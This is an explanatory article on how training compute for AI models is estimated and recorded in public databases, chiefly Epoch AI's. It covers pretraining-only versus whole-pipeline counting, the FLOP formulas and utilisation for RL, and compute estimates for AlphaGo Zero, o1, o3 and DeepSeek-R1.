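# Pretraining-only and whole-pipeline training compute in AI model databases and trend lines

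## Training stages and how their compute is measured

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or one multiplication. The largest training runs exceed 10²⁶ FLOP.

Developers seldom publish a model's training compute, so outside researchers estimate it and collect the estimates in public databases. These databases have one row per notable model, with columns such as release date, number of parameters, amount of training data and training compute. The research organisation Epoch AI keeps a widely used one. Its methods guide, *Estimation*, defines three grades of confidence by how close the true value should be to the recorded one nine times out of ten: within a factor of three for "Confident" entries, ten for "Likely" entries and about 31 for "Speculative" entries.

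To make a compute trend line, researchers plot database entries by release date, with compute on a logarithmic scale, and fit a straight line through the points. A straight line on this scale means that compute grows by a constant factor each year, and the slope gives that factor. After OpenAI released o3, Epoch AI put this factor at about four per year in an analysis of reasoning models.

A trend line for training compute is meaningful only if all its points measure the same quantity. A modern model goes through several rounds of training, and a database can record the compute for the first round alone (the pretraining-only rule) or for all the training of the released model (the whole-pipeline rule). Neither figure includes failed runs, experiments or separate helper models.

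### What each stage does

A language model is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that together predict what comes next in a text. The text is split into tokens, each a word or part of a word. During pretraining, the model predicts the next token at each point in trillions of tokens of text, and the training software slightly adjusts the parameters to make the correct token more likely. For example, the AI company Reflection pretrained its Beam model on 23.8 trillion tokens, of which about 40 percent was web text, 35 percent code and 24 percent science and mathematics (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but has had little training in following instructions.

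Post-training covers everything after pretraining. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which works the same way as pretraining but uses a much smaller collection of worked examples that show the model how to answer a request or reason through a problem.

In reinforcement learning (RL), by contrast, the model generates its own training data. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* describes the process for R1, a well-documented reasoning model. The developer draws a batch of questions, and the model writes several attempts, called rollouts, at each one. A program scores every rollout, for instance by running tests on code or checking the final answer to a mathematics problem, and sometimes another language model does the grading. The training software compares each score with the average for the same question and adjusts the parameters to make above-average attempts more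 likely. The updated model then answers the next batch.

Real pipelines don't always divide cleanly into pretraining and post-training. Reflection put a two-stage "midtraining" between the two, which extended the length of text Beam can handle to a million tokens. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for Indian languages that began as NVIDIA's finished base model and went through three phases of "continual pretraining" before any fine-tuning. Such training takes the form of pretraining but happens after a pretraining run, so careful people could classify it differently.

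### Counting the operations

The usual formula for pretraining is C = 6ND, where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The factor of 6 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) and combines the operations from two passes. In the forward pass, the model multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter, or 2N per token. Learning also requires a backward pass, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would have changed the error. This takes about twice as many operations, or 4N per token, because the software has to trace the error back both to the parameters and to the signals that pass between layers.

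Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, so the model uses only some of its parameters on a given token. For these models, N is the number of active parameters. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters in total and 23.4 billion active ones, so its pretraining took about 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the total parameter count instead would overstate the compute by a factor of 21.

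Kaplan and colleagues also left out the term for attention, the mechanism by which a model uses information from earlier tokens. Attention takes more compute as the text gets longer. For a model of the standard shape, the extra compute as a fraction of 2N is n/(12d), where n is the length of the text in tokens and d is the width of the model's internal vectors. This hardly mattered at the 1,024 tokens they worked with. With a width of 10,000, attention adds 3 percent at 4,000 tokens and doubles the compute at 120,000. Texts that long matter more for RL on long tasks than they did for pretraining in 2020.

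Supervised fine-tuning uses the same compute formula as pretraining. RL also requires compute to generate the rollouts. Generating each token takes a forward pass, or 2N FLOP, and training on it takes another forward pass and a backward pass, or 6N more. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) counts RL compute this way, at 8N per token. Repeated attempts at each question add up quickly. In the paper's experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning for three passes over 46,000 worked solutions took 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and just 50 steps of RL, with 128 questions per step and eight attempts at each, took half as much.

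The figure of 8N holds only if the developer trains on every rollout. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) counts sampling and training separately, at 2N for each token the model samples and 6N for each token used in an update. If the developer discards half the rollouts, the total is 10N per token trained on; if it discards nine in ten, the total is 26N. A developer is likely to discard some rollouts. When all the attempts at a question earn the same score, the model learns nothing from comparing them, a problem that *ROSE* (2026) reports in agentic training, where the model uses tools over many turns. A developer may drop such groups before the update.

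Conventions for counting compute differ even when no compute is wasted. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 10N, because its method also runs each rollout through a reference copy of the model, and 8N where there is no such copy. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) uses 6N and leaves out generation. For DeepSeek-R1, Epoch AI also arrived at 8N, but it counted 4N for generation and 4N for the backward pass, with no second forward pass. Its generation figure is 4N because attention in that model takes about as much compute as the parameters do at 4,000 tokens.

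None of these sums includes the compute for a scoring model. *RollPacker* (2025) describes using a 7-billion-parameter judge to grade the outputs of a 14-billion-parameter model. If a judge half the model's size processes each rollout once, it adds about N FLOP per token to the 8N, an increase of one-eighth.

Suppose a model has 100 billion active parameters (N = 10¹¹) and pretrains on 20 trillion tokens (D = 2 × 10¹³). Pretraining takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. RL on 2 trillion tokens, with every rollout used, takes 8 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹² = 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The post-training ratio, r, is post-training compute divided by pretraining compute. Here it is 13 percent, ignoring the small amount of compute used for fine-tuning. The whole pipeline takes (1 + r) times the pretraining compute, or 1.36 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

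The same run has an r of 10 percent under the 6N convention and 17 percent under the 10N convention. Differences of this size are well within the factor-of-three uncertainty of even a "Confident" database entry. But leaving out RL always makes the recorded compute too low, so averaging over many models does not cancel the error.

### Utilisation

Developers plan and pay for training in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour, and the number of useful operations performed in that time varies a great deal. Utilisation is the share of the chip's peak speed that a run achieves. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) gives the standard definition as tokens processed per second, multiplied by the operations each token requires, divided by the chip's peak speed. This counts only required operations, so calculations that the software repeats to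 save memory take time but are not counted.

Estimators also have to choose which peak speed to use. The University of Tübingen's specification page *H100* lists 1,979 trillion operations per second for NVIDIA's H100 chip in a common 16-bit number format, but this figure applies only with "sparsity", a hardware shortcut for matrices with many zeros. Without sparsity, the peak is half that, 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, which is the figure most estimates use. Eight-bit arithmetic doubles this speed. Epoch AI put the pretraining of DeepSeek-V3, the base of DeepSeek-R1, at about 23 percent utilisation against an 8-bit peak of 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Against the 16-bit peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴, the same run with the same chip-hours has a utilisation of about 35 percent.

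Epoch AI gives 30 to 50 percent as the typical hardware utilization for large training runs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* reports utilization of 21 percent. Beam and DeepSeek-V3 are both mixture-of-experts models, which lose time moving data between chips.

Utilisation affects a database's compute estimates most when a developer discloses its hardware and little else. For OpenAI's ImageGPT, Epoch AI multiplied 2,500 chip-days by a peak of 125 trillion FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 30 percent, and got 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. An error in the assumed utilisation causes the same percentage error in the result, so Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can.

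The assumption is much less reliable in RL. A chip that trains on finished text processes thousands of tokens at once and uses each parameter it fetches from memory for all of them. When generating text, it produces one token at a time and must fetch the parameters again for each, while its arithmetic units wait. Generating many rollouts together reduces this waiting until the short ones finish. *ROSE* found that three quarters of the rollouts finished within 30 percent of the time the longest took. *JigsawRL* (2026) reports that waiting for slow tools can also leave chips idle for more than half of the running time.

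*RollPacker* timed the parts of an RL step. Generating the rollouts took about 70 percent of the time, scoring them 5 to 13 percent, and updating the parameters 21 to 23 percent. Under the 8N count, generation accounts for a quarter of the operations and the update for three quarters. If the update runs at 40 percent utilisation, the whole step therefore runs at about 12 percent. *History Rhymes* (2025) measured larger shares of time for generation, at 84 to 91 percent with responses of up to 16,000 tokens and over 95 percent with limits of 32,000 or more. The same calculation gives a utilisation of at most 5 to 9 percent for the 16,000-token limit and less than 3 percent for the longer limits.

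These figures are rough. They are based on the assumption that the same chips do both jobs, and they come from synchronous systems, in which every chip waits for the last rollout to finish. Both papers timed such systems in order to propose faster ones. Beam's RL system was asynchronous, running generation and updates at the same time, so it should have spent less time waiting.

Published utilisation figures for RL often cover only part of the work. According to *Planner-R1* (2025), the RL framework verl computes utilisation only for the parameter update. *ThunderSync* (2026) divides by the duration of the whole step, including waiting time, but excludes the operations that generate the rollouts and the chips that perform them. An RL run with 40 percent utilisation during the parameter update could have 5 percent utilisation overall.

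### FLOP, GPU-hours and dollars

GPU-hours equal the number of operations divided by the peak speed, the utilisation and the 3,600 seconds in an hour. The results below are for the example model, using the 16-bit peak and utilisation of 40 percent in pretraining and 10 percent in RL.

| | Pretraining | RL | RL relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 13% |
| GPU-hours | 8.4 million | 4.5 million | 53% |
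| Cost at $2 per GPU-hour | $16.9 million | $9.0 million | 53% |

Because utilisation is four times lower in RL than in pretraining, an RL stage with 13 percent of pretraining's FLOP takes 53 percent of its GPU-hours. A claim that a model's RL used "equal compute" to its pretraining, such as the one about xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, is therefore ambiguous unless the unit is given. If the two stages are equal in FLOP, the example model must train on 15 trillion RL tokens, and the RL stage takes 34 million GPU-hours, four times as many as pretraining. If they are equal in GPU-hours, RL uses 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and r is 25 percent.

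Pretraining and RL can cost the same but use different amounts of compute, because GPU-hours vary in price. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an Epoch AI analysis, Denain and Wu (2026) assume a price between $1.50 and $3.00 per GPU-hour. *ROSE* proposes generating rollouts on chips that otherwise serve customers, which might well be cheaper than using a dedicated training cluster. If pretraining cost $3.00 per GPU-hour and RL cost $1.50, on chips of the same speed, equal budgets would buy twice as many GPU-hours for RL, and r would be 50 percent.

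Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. They caution that the share of FLOP could differ, because experiments use less of the chips' capacity than final runs do.

Their analysis, from March 2026, also shows how little agreement there is about utilisation in RL. They assume 15 to 35 percent for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. For RL, the main text gives 5 to 20 percent, but the appendix describing the simulation behind the results gives 1 to 10 percent. With utilisation set to the logarithmic midpoint of each range, the RL stage in the example needs 31 percent as many GPU-hours as pretraining under the main text's assumption and 97 percent under the appendix's. The timings from *RollPacker* fit the main text's range better, while those from *History Rhymes* at long response lengths fit only the appendix's.

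Compute estimates based on GPU-hours depend on the assumed utilisation. NVIDIA reported 140,000 H100-hours for the RL stage of its Llama-Nemotron Ultra model. Epoch AI converted this to about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP by assuming 30 percent utilisation, but noted that the rate in RL could be different. At 10 percent, the same hours would amount to 5 × 10²² FLOP.

For Beam, GPU-hours and FLOP can give very different ratios of RL to pretraining compute. Reflection pretrained the model on 6,144 chips in under four weeks, which is at most 4.1 million GPU-hours, and ran its main RL stage on about 10,500 chips of the same type for four weeks, or 7.1 million GPU-hours. RL was therefore at least 1.7 times as large as pretraining in GPU-hours. The ratio in FLOP depends on the length of the rollouts, which numbered over 100 million. At 8N FLOP per token and an average of 20,000 tokens, 100 million rollouts would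 take 11 percent as much compute as pretraining. They would have to average nearly 180,000 tokens for RL to match pretraining.

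## Before September 2024: how the databases defined training compute

### Growth estimates from 2018 to 2024

The long-run series began in May 2018 with OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez that later papers cite as *AI and Compute*. Amodei and Hernandez estimated the training compute of 15 well-known systems. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go-playing system, used over 300,000 times as much as AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network. Across the set, compute doubled every 3.4 months.

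Amodei and Hernandez measured the compute used to train a single model because they expected it to correlate best with how powerful the best models were. When a paper described the network fully, they counted the operations. Otherwise they multiplied chip time by the chip's peak speed and an assumed utilisation, usually 33 percent. They aimed only to be accurate within a factor of two or three. For AlexNet, the two methods gave 4.7 × 10¹⁷ and 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

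They gave no rule about training stages, but they had to decide what counted as training. For Google's neural architecture search, which trained 12,800 candidate networks to find a good design, they counted every candidate, for a total of 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP.

By 2021 the trend seemed to have stopped. Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, added seven newer models. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had three years earlier.

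In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected 123 systems. They estimated that training compute doubled about every 21 months until 2010 and every 5.7 months after that for most systems. A group of very large models, starting with AlphaGo in late 2015, doubled about every 10 months. They explained the earlier results by suggesting that both analyses had fitted one line to two groups. They weren't confident in this division, which they first made by eye. They recorded only each system's final training run, because papers seldom report the trial runs before it.

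This dataset grew into Epoch AI's database. In May 2024 Epoch AI refitted the trend to 333 estimates for notable models released since 2010, up from 98 in the 2022 paper. It recommended summarising recent growth as 4 to 5 times a year.

| Analysis | Models | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 systems | 2012–2018 | 11.5× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Regular-scale | 2010–2022 | 4.3× |
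| Sevilla and colleagues | Large-scale | 2015–2022 | 2.3× |
| Epoch AI | Notable | 2010–May 2024 | 4.1× |
| Epoch AI | Top 10 at release | 2010–May 2024 | 5.3× |
| Epoch AI | Top 10 at release | 2018–May 2024 | 4.2× |
| Epoch AI | Notable language models | June 2017–May 2024 | 9.5× |

Epoch AI attributed the fast growth in language models' training compute to a low starting point. Language models caught up with the largest models of other kinds around 2020, and the training compute of the top language models then grew about fivefold a year.

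Epoch AI checked its growth rate of four times a year by extrapolating from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP. This gave 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and 4 × 10²⁵ for December 2023, when Google released Gemini Ultra. The estimates for those two models are 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵. The check is weaker than it looks because the data used to estimate the growth rate include both models. Data from before June 2020 gave growth rates of 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 for the top ten, which imply a range from 8 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for March 2023.

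### The written rules

Epoch AI's written rules have favoured counting the whole pipeline from the beginning. Its January 2022 guide, *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, recommended counting the pretraining and fine-tuning of the final model and leaving out "tweak runs", the trial versions that researchers train along the way. The advice to count pretraining addressed a different problem from today's. Many systems at that time were small adaptations of a large pretrained model, so an estimator might overlook the pretraining.

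In early 2024, Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* defined training compute as the total for a system, "pretrain + finetune". Epoch AI's *Records* page, the current guide to the columns, has the same definition. In November 2023, Epoch AI added a separate column for fine-tuning compute and a link from each fine-tuned model to its base model.

Epoch AI words the rule differently on its *Estimation* page, where the figure is the total, "including pretraining, and including pretrained base models used as components", and fine-tuning compute is assigned to "its associated column". This could mean that the fine-tuning column repeats part of the total, which would agree with the *Records* page, or that fine-tuning compute appears only in its own column, which would bring the main column close to the pretraining-only rule. The word "total" makes the first reading more likely, but the wording is ambiguous.

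Suppose a developer spends 1.00 × 10²⁵ FLOP on pretraining and 1 percent of that on fine-tuning. The main column should contain 1.01 × 10²⁵ if it includes fine-tuning and 1.00 × 10²⁵ if it doesn't. A user who adds the fine-tuning column to a total that already includes it gets 1.02 × 10²⁵, an error too small for anyone to notice. If post-training were half the size of pretraining, the three figures would be 1.5, 1.0 and 2.0 × 10²⁵.

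Both pages count the base model's training compute even when another organisation trained it. A fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 2-70B therefore has at least Llama 2's compute, over 10²³ FLOP, however little compute the fine-tuning used. The training-time column, by contrast, leaves out the time spent training a previously published base model, though it covers every other phase, including RL. For a model built on a previously published one, dividing compute by training time therefore doesn't give the speed of any real training run.

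Epoch AI treats a stage as fine-tuning if the developer describes it that way or if it is a distinct phase that clearly starts from a pretrained model. By the second test, the "continual pretraining" of Raj and colleagues' Indian-language model counts as fine-tuning, because it started from a finished base model.

### When only pretraining details are public

What developers publish affects the estimates more than the databases' rules do. Epoch AI's worked example on the *Records* page is Llama 2-70B. Meta disclosed 1,720,320 GPU-hours of pretraining for it, which Epoch AI converted to 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP at 40 percent utilisation. Counting operations instead, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, gave 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Both calculations cover only pretraining, which is correct for the base model, but they leave out the fine-tuning that produced Llama 2-Chat, a conversational version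 introduced in the same Meta paper.

Someone estimating a post-trained model's compute from only these inputs would get the pretraining figure under either rule, so the entry would look the same as one for a model with no post-training. An empty fine-tuning cell can mean that the model had no fine-tuning, that nobody knows how much it had, or that nobody has filled in the cell.

Many compute fields are empty. Of the 3,731 models on the stored *Records* page, 1,429 have a figure for training compute and 260 have one for fine-tuning compute. At least 1,169 (82 percent) of the models with a training compute figure therefore have no separate fine-tuning figure. Many of those models may never have been fine-tuned. But 709 models on the page have a named base model, which means they were fine-tuned, and at least 449 of them (63 percent) have no fine-tuning figure.

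So the main column has a whole-pipeline definition but, for many models, pretraining-only contents.

When a developer publishes almost nothing about a model, Epoch AI may estimate its training compute by benchmark imputation. Researchers take models with known compute, fit an S-shaped curve of test score against compute for each benchmark, and read off the compute that would match the undisclosed model's scores. They combine the results from many benchmarks with any evidence about the developer's hardware. For leading language models of 2024, they used only comparison models about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family or more so. The estimate depends on which training stages the known compute figures include. If they include only pretraining, the imputed value is the amount of pretraining that would have produced the same scores, and better post-training in the undisclosed model would be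 counted as extra pretraining.

### Coverage, confidence and the frontier

The database includes only some models, and its criteria have changed. In early 2024, a model counted as notable if its paper had over 1,000 citations. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, the threshold is now 5,000 citations, and a model can also qualify if it cost more than $1 million to train (or 1 percent of the cost of the most expensive model so far, if that is greater), has a million monthly users, achieved a state-of-the-art result or is historically significant. Coverage is best for language and vision models since 2018 and sparse before 2010. Of the database's 3,731 models, 1,128 count as notable.

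Where a model has several versions, Epoch AI prefers the one that used the most compute. Applied strictly, this rule would favour Llama 2-Chat over Llama 2-70B, because the chat model's total is the base model's compute plus the fine-tuning compute. *Records* uses the base model as its example, which suggests that nobody considered the difference important.

According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the confidence labels gained numerical definitions in June 2024. Before that, "Confident" meant that developers or other sources had reported all the inputs, and "Speculative" meant that the estimate depended on several assumptions that could be wrong. The current definitions use bands of a factor of 3, 10 or 31 either side of the estimate. The label describes the least certain of a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size, so the compute figure can be more certain than the label indicates.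 Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of a "Speculative" estimate, because the evidence for its training time and hardware is second-hand. Its central figure is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a factor of 31 either way gives a range of 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

An entry can omit a large training stage and still fall within these bands. If a "Confident" entry gives the exact pretraining compute but leaves out post-training, the true total stays within the factor of three until post-training uses twice as much compute as pretraining.

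Epoch AI also has two definitions of a frontier model. The *Records* page defines it as a model in the top 5 by training compute at release, and marks 138 models as frontier. The overview of the database, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025), uses the top 10, as did the 2024 growth analysis. The changelog lists a clarification of the criterion in May 2025 but gives no number.

This discrepancy barely affects the trend line. Epoch AI's 2024 data gave growth of 5.32 times a year with the top 5 models and 5.27 with the top 10, and a later Epoch AI analysis also found no significant difference between the top 5, 10 and 15. Replacing the older definition had a much larger effect. Sevilla and colleagues had defined large-scale models by how far they stood above the average of their time, and applying that definition to the 2024 data gave 3.7 times a year. The cut-off can still matter for an individual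 model, since one that ranks seventh at release is a frontier model under the top-10 definition but not under the top-5 definition.

### Other trackers that use the same figures

Much of the seemingly separate evidence about training compute comes from this one database. Our World in Data, a website that charts long-run trends, used it for the chart *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2024), which is credited to "Epoch (2024) – with major processing by Our World in Data". Our World in Data's dataset *Tracking Compute-Intensive AI Models* covers Epoch AI's list of models above 10²³ FLOP. According to its description, Epoch AI estimated compute where developers had not reported it, and models kept secret may be missing. The description does not specify which training stages the compute figure includes.

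According to *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), the 2024 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, an annual report on the field, was produced with Epoch AI's help in estimating the cost of training runs from cloud rental prices. Epoch AI's own cost column, which covers 225 models, instead uses the purchase cost of the hardware, spread over its life, plus energy. The two methods can give different dollar amounts for the same run, and both leave out post-training if the underlying record covers only pretraining.

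Agreement between these trackers is therefore weak evidence that the compute figures are right. If Epoch AI's entry for a model omits a training stage, the charts built on that entry will usually omit it too.

### Why one percent did not matter

OpenAI published unusually clear figures for post-training in this period. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. Pretraining took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP). For the largest model, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and RL took 60, together 1.8 percent of the pretraining compute.

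InstructGPT is only one model, and a developer could have used more compute to post-train another. But leaving out 1 or 2 percent of a model's compute is a much smaller error than others in the database. The two estimates for Llama 2's pretraining differ by 9 percent, and Sevilla and colleagues allowed for errors of up to a factor of two in every entry. If training compute grows fourfold a year, it rises by 1.8 percent in under five days, so leaving out InstructGPT's post-training distorts the trend about as much as misdating its release by a few days.

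Leaving out post-training compute affects the slope of the trend line even less. If post-training takes the same share of compute for every model, including it moves all the points up by the same distance on a logarithmic scale and leaves the growth rate unchanged. The slope changes only if that share changes over time.

### Game-playing systems

AlphaGo Zero did not fit this pattern. DeepMind trained it by RL from the start, so it had no pretraining, and a strict pretraining-only rule would put its training compute at zero. The system learned by playing against itself, and before each move it explored possible continuations by running its neural network on the positions it reached. The training software then used the finished games to update the network. Self-play served the same purpose as generating rollouts when a language model is trained by RL.

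Epoch AI left AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master out of its 2024 growth analysis, describing them as "non-central examples of modern machine learning" because most of their compute went into simulating games to produce data. Including them lowered the growth rate of frontier models' training compute after 2018 from 4.2 to 3.3 times a year. Sevilla and colleagues had earlier found that the training compute of record-setting models had doubled every 8.5 months since 2016 with the two systems included, and every 7.5 months without them.

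The early estimates for AlphaGo Zero clearly included self-play. One was 300,000 times AlexNet's compute, which implies at least 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, and Lyzhov used about 2 × 10²³. But a later Epoch AI table, published with an analysis of training cluster sizes, lists only 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero, about 300 times less than Lyzhov's figure.

The details of the training run explain the difference. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) reports that the larger version of the system had 40 blocks of two main layers each and learned from 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions. One forward pass through such a network takes about 3.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. Tripling this to include the backward pass and multiplying by 6.3 billion positions gives 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, Epoch AI's later figure.

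Assuming one forward pass per simulation, self-play took about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 500 times as much as the updates. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* quotes DeepMind's total of 29 million games and estimates an average of 211 moves per game, and Silver and colleagues used 1,600 simulations per move. The assumption makes the result somewhat too high, since some simulations needed no new pass, but it is within a factor of about two of the older estimates. The later figure therefore appears to leave out self-play entirely.

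The revision changes the best-known comparison in the series, between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. With the later table's figures for both, AlphaGo Zero took about 1,400 times as much compute as AlexNet, not 300,000 times. The growth rate calculated from those two systems alone falls from 12 times a year to 4.2.

The row for AlphaZero, a successor that also played chess, mixes the two ways of counting. It lists 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP and 5,064 chips. *The role of trust in human-machine teaming and lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2020) reports that DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's first-generation AI chips and 64 of the second generation to train the networks. The hardware column therefore includes the first-generation chips, which generated the games, but the compute column apparently leaves out their computation. All 5,064 chips, running at the first-generation chip's peak of 92 trillion operations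 per second, would have finished that much compute in about four minutes.

Other rows kept their large values. AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the video game StarCraft II, is listed at 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, within a factor of two of the 2.0 × 10²³ that Lyzhov calculated from chip time. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, is listed at 6.7 × 10²² FLOP. Google's architecture search is listed at 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, close to OpenAI's original figure, which included all 12,800 candidate networks.

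The database therefore has no single convention for counting the compute a system spends generating its own training data. The estimate of 8N FLOP per token for a language model's RL includes 2N for generating the rollouts. Comparing AlphaGo Zero with such a model on equal terms would require the older figure of about 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

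## September 2024 to April 2025: o1, DeepSeek-R1, o3 and the first estimates of reinforcement learning compute

### What changed with o1

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely used reasoning model. Reasoning models write out a long series of intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI used reinforcement learning (RL) to improve o1's reasoning, having earlier used RL to make InstructGPT follow instructions.

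*Learning to reason with LLMs*, OpenAI's launch post for o1, reported that the model's scores kept rising with more reinforcement learning (RL) and with more time spent on each answer. The gains from RL gave developers a reason to make that stage of training much larger. The gains from longer answer times weakened the link between test scores and training compute, since a model can score higher by writing more tokens per answer, without any further training.

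Outsiders could not work out how much compute the RL had taken, because OpenAI did not publish the model's size, the number of RL tokens or the chip-hours. It did not name the base model either. *o1 a technical primer*, an explainer on the Alignment Forum, calls OpenAI "characteristically quiet about the details".

### The chart that put o3 at ten times o1

The first clue about scale came in April 2025, when OpenAI released o3. The launch video showed a chart of scores on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for high-school students, against training compute. On the chart, the final version of o3 had ten times the training compute of the final version of o1. The presenters didn't explain whether the compute axis measured all training or only RL.

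Epoch AI argued that the chart's compute axis almost certainly showed RL compute rather than total training compute. The earliest version of o1 on the chart had about one ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored around 25 percent, which is hard to believe if that compute covered all of its training. If the axis showed total compute, OpenAI would also have had to train many versions of o1 on base models whose pretraining had barely begun.

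Some numbers strengthen the first argument. Suppose that o3's total was 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024. The earliest o1 would then have used 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, just over 1 percent of what GPT-3 used in 2020. Yet *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model, reports that GPT-4o itself scored only 9.3 percent on the 2024 AIME. If the axis covers RL alone, a score of 25 percent is unremarkable, because DeepSeek's model scored 15.6 percent before any RL.

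OpenAI's written announcement (2025) also suggests this, since it describes "an additional order of magnitude" of training compute in a passage about scaling up RL. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports a more than tenfold increase from o1 to o3, but it cites OpenAI for the figure, so it is not independent evidence.

The effect of a tenfold increase in RL compute on total training compute depends on how much RL used relative to pretraining. If o1 and o3 had the same base model and o1's RL took 1 percent of that model's pretraining compute, then o3's took 10 percent and whole-pipeline compute grew by only about 9 percent. If o1's RL took 30 percent, o3's took three times the pretraining compute and whole-pipeline compute about tripled. The two models would have identical compute entries in either case under the pretraining-only rule. Epoch AI pointed out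 that nobody outside OpenAI knows how it measures training compute for these models, so the factor of ten may or may not include the compute used for scoring and discarded rollouts.

### The first estimate for DeepSeek-R1

To turn the ratio into an amount, researchers needed a comparable model with published details. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and its scores were close to o1's. DeepSeek reported results for both models on 11 benchmarks, and o1 led on six.

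Ege Erdil of Epoch AI estimated the RL compute within days. DeepSeek had first trained an experimental model called R1-Zero by applying RL directly to the base model of DeepSeek-V3. Erdil rebuilt that run from five quantities:

- The plots in DeepSeek's paper showed about 8,000 training steps.
- The paper did not give the number of questions per step, so Erdil took 1,024 from DeepSeek's earlier work.
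- The same earlier work supplied the figure of 64 rollouts per question.
- The average rollout, read from another plot, was about 4,000 tokens long.
- Each token took 8 FLOP per active parameter, and the model has 37 billion active parameters.

The first four figures multiply to 2.1 trillion tokens. At 8 × 37 billion FLOP per token, the RL took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Pretraining the base model on 14.8 trillion tokens took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the RL used almost 20 percent as much compute as pretraining.

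Erdil called the batch size the biggest uncertainty and said that 512 questions per step, which would halve the result, was quite plausible. R1 also went through a second round of RL, but few details of it were published. Erdil's final estimate for everything after pretraining was about $1 million, equally likely to be too high or too low, on top of $5 million for pretraining.

In its later analysis of o1 and o3, Epoch AI used the 20 percent figure as a baseline, with reservations. OpenAI might have been less efficient than DeepSeek, which had fewer chips and more reason to economise, or more efficient, because OpenAI had reportedly worked on reasoning models since 2023. The models could also differ in size. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1, and DeepSeek charged $2.20 for R1. Epoch AI took o1's higher running costs as a sign that it was the larger model, whereas Erdil had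 attributed most of the price difference to OpenAI's profit margin.

### DeepSeek's own figures

In September 2025 Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the supplementary material disclosed R1's training cost for the first time, which was $294,000 in addition to about $6 million for the base model.

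The updated *DeepSeek-R1* preprint reports a total of 147,000 chip-hours on NVIDIA's H800s, of which R1-Zero took 101,000, R1 took 41,000 and creating fine-tuning data took 5,000. The R1-Zero figure matches the description of the run, in which 512 chips ran for about 198 hours.

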